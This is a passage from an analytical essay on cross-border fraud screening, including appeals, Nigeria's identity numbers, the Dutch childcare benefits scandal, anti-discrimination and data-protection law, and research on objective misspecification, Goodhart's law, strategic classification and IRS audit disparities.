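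Automated visits from several countries, like those by Afroz and colleagues, are cheaper but miss refusals at checkout. They also can't show whether a restriction matches the level of abuse. Giotsas and Fayed could compare restrictions with abuse for shared internet addresses because Cloudflare has data on both the traffic and the limits websites apply to it.

Complaints include details that tests miss, such as how long a company held someone's money. *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses complaints to the American consumer-finance regulator, published with some details blacked out. The language models in the study sometimes treated a bank's poor customer service as evidence of a scam, so researchers who sort complaints automatically have to check the results by hand. Complaints also can't be used to calculate a wrongful-block rate, because they don't show how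 many honest customers had no trouble. People in Lagos are unlikely to write to an American regulator, and those who never managed to open an account may not complain to anyone.

Akindahunsi proposes that money-transfer companies publish their false-positive rates for each route. This would give outsiders a figure they can't measure themselves, provided the companies also disclosed how they learned the outcomes of blocked transfers. If a company bans a country outright, no sample is needed, because every legitimate transfer is blocked and the rate is 100%.

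## Letting individuals clear themselves: proof, appeal and law

A company that doesn't want to ban a whole country needs a way for honest people there to show that they are honest. It can ask them for more proof, start them on low limits, hold their money for a while or take a deposit. If it still refuses someone by mistake, a working appeals process can correct the error. Customers can also turn to the law, but it offers them little help when the company is foreign.

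### Checks, limits, holds and deposits

In the invented country A, 2,940 honest customers and 190 fraudsters have no record of good payments. Each wants to make one $100 payment. The fraud risk in this group is about 6%, so a firm that refuses customers above a 1% risk refuses them all and earns nothing from them.

The firm could instead use step-up verification, which asks a customer it doubts for further proof, such as an identity document and a selfie. Suppose 85% of the honest customers complete the check and 10% of the fraudsters get past it. The firm then serves 2,499 honest customers and 19 fraudsters, a risk of about 0.75%. It makes $618, so it can spend up to 20 cents on each check. The check still shuts out 441 honest people, who may lack a suitable document or have a poor camera, but a refusal would have shut out all 2,940.

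If better forgeries let 20% of fraudsters pass, the risk among all applicants who pass rises to 1.5% and the firm loses money. It breaks even when about 13% of fraudsters pass. Better forgeries can therefore lead a firm to go back to refusing everyone, even though its honest customers have not changed.

If the firm's fee is 1% of each payment, a low payment limit leaves the cut-off at 1%, because it reduces the firm's gain and loss in the same proportion. But the limit makes it cheaper to find out who is honest. With a first payment of $10, the firm loses $1,587 on the whole group, compared with $15,870 at $100. Once the chargebacks have arrived and the firm has closed the 190 fraudulent accounts, the honest customers bring in $2,940 with their next $100 payments. Until then, those customers can't use the service for anything large, such as school fees.

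This plan fails if fraudsters behave well until the limit rises, a tactic that Smile ID calls identity farming. TechCabal reports that Smile ID found attacks on logins, account recovery and similar steps to be five times as common as fraud at registration. A firm should therefore check even long-standing customers again when they change phones or withdraw an unusually large sum. If an account is hijacked, its owner is a victim and should keep their good record.

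A firm that pays money out to its customers can protect itself by holding those payouts for a time. If it holds each payment for 60 days, a freelancer who earns $1,000 a month will always have about $2,000 out of reach. If it holds only a fifth of each payment for the same period, that amount falls to about $400.

A deposit would need to cover about $84 of each $100 payment for the firm to break even on a group with a 6% risk. Few people who need a payment service could afford that. A fraudster might also pay the deposit with another stolen card, so the firm would have to require a bank transfer. Because the firm gains by keeping a deposit, somebody independent should decide disputes about it.

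A local partner can spare customers some of this. A partner that bears the losses from people it approves has a reason to check them carefully, and it probably knows local documents better than a foreign firm does. But it may refuse the same people the foreign firm would, since it has its own cut-off. In PayPal's arrangement with Paga, the local check adds to the foreign one, so customers have to satisfy both companies. Neither company appears to have said publicly which of them bears the losses.

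### Nigeria's identity numbers and forged documents

Nigeria's two identity numbers make remote checks much easier than they were in 2004. A customer enters a Bank Verification Number (BVN) or National Identification Number (NIN) and takes a selfie. The company, or a firm like Smile ID, compares the name and face with the official record. A forged card doesn't help a fraudster pass this check, because the company relies on the record.

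Many honest people lack one or both numbers. By late 2025, Nigeria, which has well over 200 million people, had issued roughly 120 million NINs and a little more than half as many BVNs. Children account for much of the gap, but women and people in rural areas are also less likely to have the numbers. Banks issue the BVN, so adults without a bank account usually don't have one. A company that asks for both numbers excludes everyone who has only a NIN, and a customer whose name is spelled differently in the two records can also fail the check.

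Nigerians abroad had particular difficulty with the BVN until Nigeria opened an online platform for non-residents. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) names the platform, along with competitive exchange rates, as a reason remittances to Nigeria rose to about $23 billion in 2025.

Fraudsters have responded by stealing real identities. TechCabal reports that they collect national identification numbers, bank verification numbers and passport photos on a large scale in West Africa, then pass them to people who open or take over accounts. Impersonation makes up about two-thirds of attempted fraud there. In French-speaking Africa, where stricter rules on biometric data lead companies to rely on documents, about two-thirds of rejected checks involve document fraud. The figures come from a company that sells identity checks, but the contrast is consistent with fraudsters attacking whatever a check depends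 on.

Artificial intelligence has made both methods cheaper. Smile ID recorded a 250% rise in high-quality forgeries, often ordinary-looking documents with a replaced or synthetic face. It also says each further attempt now costs almost nothing, so firms need to limit attempts per face, device and identity number.

Some proof is much harder to forge. Modern passports contain a chip that many phones can read, and the issuing state digitally signs the data on it. A forger can copy a passport's appearance but can't produce a valid signature for a different photograph. Reading the chip would probably have exposed the fake Japanese passports that Kled received. A firm can't make this check the only option, though, because many honest Nigerians have no passport.

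### What an appeal needs

A refused customer first needs a reason. Paga's founder would not say why PayPal had closed Abdulaziz's account, so Abdulaziz could not show that PayPal had misunderstood something. A reason is useful if it includes the fact in doubt and the evidence that would settle it, for example that the invoice doesn't match the sender's name and a signed contract would help.

The timing of checks matters too. Precious, the data analyst whose payment PayPal held, asked the company not to let users think their accounts were fine and then restrict them "once received", according to WeeTracker. If PayPal had asked its questions before the client paid, she could have arranged another way to receive the money.

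The person who hears the appeal needs the power to reverse the decision and enough information to do so. A reviewer who sees only a high score can do little except agree with it. Reviewers also need to know they won't be blamed whenever a customer they let through turns out to be a fraudster, since some will. In the group with a 6% risk, a reviewer who never let a fraudster through would almost certainly be refusing many honest people.

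An appeal also needs a deadline, with a consequence if the firm misses it. For instance, the firm could have 14 days to present specific evidence or release the money. Without a rule like this, ignoring an appeal has the same effect as rejecting it.

Finally, a successful appeal has to change the data. Otherwise the next version of the model will learn from the original mistake, and other companies that received the fraud flag will keep acting on it. In the audit example, the model marked 2,780 payments from A for blocking, of which 980 were honest. Suppose the firm blocks them all and records them as fraud. If a tenth of the honest customers appeal and win, the firm corrects 98 labels, but its data still show 2,682 frauds when there were only 1,800. Appeals can't replace a release sample, because most wrongly blocked people never appeal. The firm should also record the blocks that weren't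 overturned as unknown.

If customers from one country win their appeals much more often than customers from other countries, the firm is probably blocking that country's customers too readily.

### Whether explaining a block teaches fraudsters

Firms often refuse to explain a block because fraudsters could use the explanation to get past the next one. This concern is well founded, since the ordinary model in the Nairobi experiment became less accurate when people could see its weights. Money-laundering law also generally forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them to the authorities, so the bank sometimes can't give the real reason for a block.

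An explanation doesn't have to include the model's weights or even mention the score. Paga's public warning against photographing a picture of an identity card helps an honest person fix the problem at once. A fraudster who has only a picture of someone else's card also learns what is wrong, but still can't photograph the card itself.

Fraudsters can also learn by trial and error, as the one with 30 SIM cards did, while an honest customer usually has one account and can't experiment. Secrecy therefore disadvantages honest people more than organised fraudsters.

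How much a firm should reveal depends on how easy the signal is to fake. If it announces that it blocks anyone who makes more than four payments an hour, fraudsters will make only four. Proof of a year's employment is harder to fake, because a fraudster needs an employer who will confirm it. A firm can keep rules like the payment limit secret and still tell the customer which documents would lift the block.

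Where the details really are sensitive, an independent person can review them in confidence. The EU's highest court took this approach in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessor had used her data. If the assessor believed this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

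### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-documented example of real fraud by a few people leading a government to suspect much larger groups. The state pays part of parents' childcare costs, from about a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest. The tax authority pays in advance and checks later, which makes the system quick but easy to abuse.

In April 2013, NL Times' *Bulgarians Commit Fraud* (2013) summarised a television report, based on a police investigation in Rotterdam, about gangs who brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and opened bank accounts for them. The gangs then claimed benefits in their names, gave them a little cash and sent them home. DutchNews.nl's *Most Bulgarian benefit fraud fines remain unpaid* (2014) reported that the tax authority later imposed 805 fines but had collected only 55 by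 early 2014, and didn't know where 510 of the people fined lived.

DutchNews.nl's *Opposition MPs want answers over Bulgarian benefit fraud* (2013) reported that MPs from all sides demanded a debate with Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister. In May, Weekers survived a no-confidence motion from seven opposition parties (listed in NL Times' *Weekers Survives Debate*, 2013). The tax authority set up a special team against organised abuse the same year.

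The Bulgarian fraud strengthened this policy but did not start it. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020), by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dates the growing focus on fraud to 2011. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that the tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new anti-fraud work, and that this target rewarded it for large repayments whether or not the accusations were right.

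The tax authority introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect, and it scored new ones on several dozen risk factors. One factor was not having Dutch citizenship, which raised an applicant's score. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments on the highest-scoring ones and sent those to an official, without telling the official why the score was high.

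The citizenship factor separated Dutch people from everyone else, although it did not distinguish Ghanaians from Germans. This makes it hard to accept the government's statement to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The tax authority had a legitimate reason to look at the status of foreign applicants, because they qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the regulator concluded that the authority could have used less intrusive information to check this.

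Officials themselves also searched for applicants of particular nationalities. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Even if everyone in the alert had cheated, at least 97% of the people investigated were not involved.

The regulator found three unlawful uses of nationality: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to look for organised fraud. It ruled that the last two were also discriminatory. In May 2018, the tax authority still held second nationalities for 1.4 million people, more than four years after it should have removed them, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not select people by nationality.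 In 2019, the head of the benefits office admitted this was not correct or complete.

The regulator later fined the tax authority a record €2.75 million. Its usual policy limited fines to €1 million per breach, as Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* explains. In 2022 it fined the authority again over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. People on the list could be refused a repayment plan, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

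### What the model did and what officials and the law did

The model only selected whose application an official would examine. Officials and courts, through the way they applied a very strict law, made parents repay a whole year's benefits for a small mistake.

Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €12,500. The state pays 96%, or €12,000, and the parents should pay the remaining €500 but manage only €300. Under a proportionate rule, they would be entitled to 96% of the €12,300 actually paid and would have to return €192. Under the "all or nothing" approach, they had to return all €12,000. A high-earning family that made the same mistake would have had to return only about €4,200, the full amount it had received.

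A second rule made the debt harder to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. The family in the example would have passed that limit because of a €200 mistake.

The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), blames all three branches of the state. Parliament and the cabinet had passed a law without a hardship clause. Officials pursued whole groups of parents under an "80/20" approach, accepting that some of them were innocent. The highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019. The tax authority often didn't answer when parents asked what was wrong with their applications, so parents could not correct even a missing signature.

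Under the law as it stood, even a random check could ruin a family that had made a mistake, and the model made this more likely for people without Dutch citizenship. With a proportionate law and a working appeal, an unfair score would have meant some paperwork and a delay for many foreign parents. The number of victims the model selected is unknown, partly because the inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to the model.

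Parents faced debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their jobs, homes or marriages. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that hundreds of children were taken from their parents as a result, although the effect of the debts is difficult to separate from a family's other problems. The government resigned in January 2021.

### Compensation and new fraud cases

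By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and spent about €6.9 billion on putting things right, according to *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Each victim gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. Not counting claims for further damage, a family that used every scheme received about €117,500 in money and support, according to another Tweede Kamer document.

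The compensation scheme's quick first test turned down 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. Courts had set the compensation office a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The office owed penalties for missing them, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

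More than 20,000 parents have also claimed for further damage, and the government expects about 26,000 to do so. It still aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

The same letter responds to a report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. These parents had supposedly lost their benefits without first being asked for documents, but NRC cited records suggesting that the tax authority had written to them. The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete, because the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. The government will not reassess anybody, so the true number of victims will probably remain uncertain. After so many years, it is often impossible to establish who was in the right.

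A similar fraud came to light in May 2026. People, most of whom gave foreign addresses, had registered for DigiD, the Dutch online identity system, apparently without knowing what it was for, and others seem to have used their identities to obtain tax refunds. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the cabinet is considering stricter rules for selecting tax returns to check. The tax authority has already stopped payments to people linked to the suspicious patterns. Whether the same mistakes recur depends on how closely the new rules follow those patterns and how quickly an honest person with a foreign address can get a payment released.

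### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, including risk management and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those used to detect financial fraud. Refusing a payment isn't on the high-risk list either, so these duties usually won't apply to a payment company's fraud model. The list does include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so it would cover a model like the Dutch one.

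These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and for systems of this kind they now start on 2 December 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which should make audits easier.

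The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers many fraud models. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but it must let the person contest them before a human. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions, for example to monitor fraud. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22 but still requires human review on request.

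European anti-discrimination law offers limited protection against penalties based on country. The EU directive on racial equality covers services but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that a Danish lender had not discriminated on the basis of ethnic origin when it asked a customer for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The court reasoned that country of birth does not by itself determine ethnicity. A company could use the same argument to defend requiring extra verification from everyone born in Nigeria.

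Britain's Equality Act 2010 is stricter, because its definition of race includes nationality and national origins. A company that refuses a customer for being Nigerian discriminates directly, and it can't defend itself by showing that Nigerians have a higher fraud rate. A rule about Nigerian addresses or bank cards is more likely to count as indirect discrimination, because it also affects other people and misses some Nigerians. The company can justify such a rule if it is a proportionate way to prevent fraud. A court would probably ask whether checks or limits would have worked nearly as well.

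The United States has no general federal law against national-origin discrimination by online businesses. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers places such as hotels and restaurants, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. An 1866 law protects the right to make contracts regardless of race. The Supreme Court has interpreted race in that law to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not country of origin alone. California's Unruh Act goes further and covers businesses generally. In 2019, the state's supreme court ruled that people who had intended to use the payment company Square could sue over an exclusion in its online terms without first signing up.

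Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 has a rule on automated decisions much like Article 22 of the GDPR, including the right to contest them before a human. It also applies to foreign companies that process the data of people in Nigeria. The regulator's detailed guidance took effect in September 2025. In principle, someone in Lagos can therefore demand a human review if a foreign company's model closes their account.

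### Who can sue over a country ban

| Person refused | Most promising claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian in London, refused by a British firm because of nationality | Direct discrimination under the Equality Act | Proving that nationality was the reason |
| London resident with a Lagos bank card, refused because of the card | Indirect discrimination under the Equality Act | The firm can argue that the rule is proportionate |
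| Nigerian in California, refused because of national origin | Unruh Act | Usually has to prove intent |
| Customer in Lagos, refused by an EU company's model | Human review under the GDPR | The reviewer may refuse again |
| Customer in Lagos, refused by an American company | Human review under Nigeria's Data Protection Act | Hard to enforce abroad |

The GDPR protects the customer in Lagos because it covers companies established in the EU wherever their customers live. American civil rights laws mostly protect people in the United States. The Equality Act does not state whether its rules on services protect customers abroad, so a British court would have to decide.

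Contracts add another obstacle. Kled's terms put its agreements with Nigerian users under Delaware law and allowed it to demand their earnings back if a local court invalidated their consent, according to MEXC. A Nigerian court might refuse to enforce such terms, but few people would take that risk over $25. Regulators are in a stronger position than individual users. Nigeria fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, $220 million over its treatment of users and their data. But regulators have less leverage over a company that has already left Nigeria, because it no longer has a large business there to protect, as Meta does.

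These laws generally don't require a foreign company to do business in Nigeria. Data protection law can make a company explain a decision and have a human reconsider it, but the human may only confirm that the company doesn't serve the country. The customer then gets a prompt, reasoned answer but still has no way to clear themselves.

The law can even make a ban more attractive, because a company that blocks Nigerians before they can open an account avoids most of the work of registering with the regulator, handling appeals and answering requests for data. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to stay in country A, another $5,000 a month in legal costs would raise the break-even point from about 38,400 payments to about 44,800. Companies could share some of that cost, and the central bank has proposed a common compliance platform for Nigerian financial-technology firms. A legislature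 could also require a company that bans a country to publish its evidence and a date for reconsidering the ban.

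## What the pattern shows about objectives under adversaries

Whatever the law requires, a firm usually counts its fees and fraud losses but leaves out most of the harm to the honest people it refuses. This is objective misspecification, a gap between what a system optimises and what its makers or society want from it. The omission may do little damage while the firm can easily tell honest customers from fraudsters, but it can do a great deal once fraudsters learn to look honest.

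### How fraudsters make the omission costly

A firm that ignores harm to customers still has a reason to accept honest ones, because each brings in a fee. But once fraudsters copy normal behaviour, the most profitable policy may be to refuse everyone from a country with more fraud, and the firm doesn't count the harm this does to honest people there.

Suppose refusing an honest customer does them $5 of harm. The table compares a firm that ignores this harm with one that counts it, before and after 80% of the fraudsters in countries A and B learn to look normal.

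| | Before imitation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers refused only because the firm ignores harm | 499, all in B | 9,310, all in A |
| Harm to them | $2,495 | $46,550 |
| What the firm saves by refusing this group | $1,283 | $6,530 |
| Net cost of the omission | $1,212 | $40,020 |

The omission costs 33 times as much after the imitation, although the numbers of honest customers and fraudsters and the harm from each refusal are unchanged. The table leaves out harm to fraud victims that the firm doesn't bear. Accepting the 9,310 customers would let in 160 more frauds, so the omission would do net damage unless each fraud caused more than about $250 of that harm.

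A fraud team judged only on losses can reach the same result by writing a rule, without any model. The argument could therefore apply to PayPal's 2004 ban, but PayPal has not published how it weighed the costs.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the goal mentions, and score higher.

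Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the goal includes only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1.

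The theorem doesn't require an adversary, but it assumes that giving up an attribute the goal omits always helps achieve the goal. In fraud screening, refusing a low-risk honest customer only loses the firm its $1 fee. The fee therefore protects most honest customers from refusal while their risk scores stay below the cut-off, even though the firm ignores their interests. Imitation pushed the scores of 9,310 people above the cut-off at once, and they lost that protection.

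Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by periodically revising the goal as the situation changes. A sudden rise in refusals from one country would be a good time for a fraud team to revise its goal.

### Goodhart's law when nobody fakes the objective

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that causes the relationship between a goal and its stand-in measure to collapse. They distinguish four kinds:

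- **Regressional:** choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** optimisation leads to unusual conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
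- **Adversarial:** somebody with different aims causes the breakdown.

Fraudsters who browse before buying make normal browsing a much weaker signal of honesty, but they don't fake the firm's objective. Fees and chargebacks are still real money, and the firm measures its profit as accurately as before. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The authorities could have discovered the trick by checking where the snakes came from, but a firm that audits its profit figures will find nothing wrong with them.

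The fraudsters change which policy earns the most. Before the imitation, the most profitable policy was $1,212 worse than one that counted the harm to customers, and afterwards it was $40,020 worse. This is close to an extremal effect, because profit roughly tracked the wider good under the old conditions and no longer does. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for an opponent who creates extremal effects, but fraudsters gain nothing when a firm refuses honest people in Lagos.

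A firm may therefore have two separate problems. Retraining the model can make its risk scores accurate again, but the calculation still leaves out the same harm.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimising the measure doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the form depends on how likely extreme gaps between the goal and the measure are. Their theorem isn't about fraud, but rare, extreme harms matter here too. If one refused customer in 200 loses $1,000 and the others lose 10 cents each, the average loss is about $5.10. A survey of 100 refused customers would have a 61% chance of missing every large loss and putting the average at 10 cents.

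### Who pays when a firm demands more proof

Firms under attack often ask for more proof instead of refusing people outright. Researchers call this kind of problem strategic classification. An institution sets a rule, people spend time or money to meet it, and the institution takes their response into account. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the effect on the people who deserve to pass:

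social burden = average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost of being accepted

Suppose a firm screens for fraud by asking each user for two units of proof, such as certified documents. A unit costs an honest person $10 in country A, where offices are far away and slow, and $1 in country B. Fraudsters can forge a unit for $4 and make $18 from each account before forgery costs, so they profit by $10 per account. The firm raises the requirement to five units, the lowest number that makes fraud unprofitable. The cost to each honest user rises from $20 to $50 in A and from $2 to $5 in B.

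The rule doesn't mention country, but it has widened the gap from $18 to $45. Anyone in A who values the account at less than $50 will give up. The requirement also costs honest people in A two and a half times as much as it costs fraudsters.

Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this. If higher standards are always harder to meet, any cut-off that is more accurate than the one that would be best if nobody adapted also increases the social burden. A stricter cut-off also generally widens the gap between groups if one group finds the same proof harder to provide, or if its honest members look riskier to begin with. They therefore suggest that institutions consider cut-offs between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy.

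The researchers illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cut-off increased the burden more for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed the cost of raising a score by one point, so the size of the difference in burden is only illustrative.

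By comparing several models, a firm may also be able to reduce the burden with little loss of accuracy. In experiments in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), models with similar accuracy could impose very different burdens, and the most accurate models consistently imposed smaller burdens than moderately accurate ones.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an institution that must apply one rule to two groups, one of which finds the rule harder to game. It finds that the institution wrongly excludes some qualified members of that group and wrongly admits some unqualified members of the other.

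For example, suppose everyone with a natural trust score of 5 or more is honest and everyone below 5 is a fraudster. An account is worth $30 to each person. Raising the score by a point costs $30 in A and $10 in B, so people in A will add at most one point and people in B at most three. With a cut-off of 6, the firm judges A correctly but admits fraudsters from B who start between 3 and 5. With a cut-off of 8, it judges B correctly but refuses honest people in A who start below 7. With a cut-off of 7, it admits fraudsters from B who start between 4 and 5 and refuses honest people in A who start below 6.

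Hu and colleagues show that paying for people's documents can backfire. Suppose the firm uses a cut-off of 6 and then subsidises documents in A, so that a point costs $10 there too. It can now raise the cut-off to 8 and judge customers in both countries correctly. An honest customer in either country with a natural score of 6 used to pay nothing and now pays $20. Only the firm is better off, provided the fraud it prevents would have cost more than the subsidy. Subsidies don't always have this effect, and a firm can avoid it by leaving the cut-off where it was.

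### What American tax audits show

These results are mathematical, and the costs in the examples are invented. The strongest empirical test of whether the choice of target determines who bears the burden is a study of audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

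The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They checked the estimates against about 2.5 million matched voter records from North Carolina, in which people had stated their race. They then calculated the gap in audit rates using one method that should understate it and another that should overstate it. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers.

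Much of the gap in audit rates was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS selects most audits of these claimants automatically, without using race. Black claimants still had higher audit rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which serve the same purpose as a release sample. They ranked the EITC returns in this sample by different targets and selected the top 1.45%, to match the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. Some rankings used the true errors, which the IRS can't know in advance, and others used a model's predictions. The table gives the lower estimates of the racial gap.

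| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reversed the gap. Overclaimed credits often come from mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and these mistakes were more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of underreported tax mostly came from people who hid business income, few of whom were Black. Elzayn and colleagues also compared models that predicted the dollar amount of overclaimed credits with models that predicted only whether the overclaim exceeded a set amount, and found no evidence that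 this choice explained the gap.

The target explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2 in reality. Prediction errors may account for part of the rest. For example, the records the IRS uses to check family relationships were more often missing the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

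Returns selected by predicting the broader target also had more underreported tax, averaging $10,164 compared with $5,952 for the narrower target. But audits of EITC returns with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 each, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The researchers estimate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, although the IRS might have to do fewer audits at first.

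Audit selection differs from cross-border fraud modelling. An audited taxpayer can still prove that the return was correct, although the IRS usually withholds any refund in the meantime. The IRS had also left out other kinds of underreported tax, rather than the harm to the people it audited. The simulations kept taxpayers' behaviour fixed, so they don't test what happens when opponents adapt. They do show that two reasonable targets can place the burden on different groups even when the selection method never uses group membership.

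The IRS has since changed its methods. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector for tax administration, describes a new scoring model and two trials, including one that examines the business expenses of people who claim these credits. The responsible division started 86,521 EITC audits, 53% fewer than the 183,607 it started the year before. This spares many Black taxpayers an audit but doesn't by itself change the ratio between the groups. When the inspector reported, the IRS had no results on the racial gap and had not set a measurable goal for reducing it.

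### The case that the firm is simply right

A defender of fraud models can reply that the objective is fine because country predicts fraud. On this view, a firm that uses country correctly is practising accurate statistical discrimination, which means judging people partly by their group's average when information about the individual is incomplete. Donohue (2005), in *The Law and Economics of Antidiscrimination Law*, distinguishes this from discrimination based on animus, or hostility. A merchant who refuses Nigerians out of dislike gives up profitable sales, so competitors can gain by accepting them. If the merchant is right about the risk, competitors gain nothing by accepting them.

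The economist Edmund Phelps set out the basic idea in 1972, for employers who see only an imperfect test of a worker's ability:

best estimate = r × individual's score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. The group average affects the employer's estimate more when the test is less reliable. Suppose two applicants each score 80, and their groups average 60 and 70. The employer's estimates are 76 and 78 if r is 0.8, and 64 and 72 if r is 0.2.

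Imitation makes behaviour a less reliable signal, so an unbiased statistician would also give country more weight. The shift towards country is therefore not evidence that the objective is wrong. The two accounts differ over whether the firm should refuse everyone who scores above its own cut-off, given the harm refusals do to other people.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist writing in the early 1970s, showed that such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little skill from a group, they reward its members less for training, so fewer of them train. Similarly, when foreign firms refuse people from a country, honest people there have less reason to apply or to collect the documents those firms want, so the fraud rate among applicants can rise. Each firm's estimate of that rate can be accurate, even though the rate might fall if several firms opened their services to the country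 together.

The moral objection is that people deserve to be judged on their own conduct. In a 2003 book on profiling, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that nearly all judgements about individuals rely on generalisations. A year of undisputed purchases is evidence of honesty only because other people with such records have usually been honest. Schauer also accepted that some accurate generalisations can be worth avoiding, for instance because decision-makers tend to give traits like race too much weight.

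If Schauer is right, the more convincing objection is to what a particular generalisation does to people, since the objection can't be to generalising itself. Customers can't change where they were born, though they can build up a purchase record. Many firms also use country in the same way, so the same honest people are refused repeatedly while other customers benefit from lower fraud losses. Some people would consider this unfair even if the total benefits exceeded the harm. Others would accept it for small inconveniences, much as many people accept higher car-insurance premiums for young drivers. The objection is strongest when people have no practical way to show that the generalisation is wrong about them.

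A release sample could show whether the scores are accurate, but both accounts are compatible with accurate scores. The defender's case would be strongest if refused customers could easily find an equally good service elsewhere, or if fraud did victims so much uncounted harm that a strict cut-off was right for everybody. Evidence that honest people lose far more by being refused than the firm saves would favour the misspecification account. So would a trial in which the firm had to compensate those people and then chose to accept most of them. A fall in the fraud rate after several firms opened their services would support Arrow's explanation.

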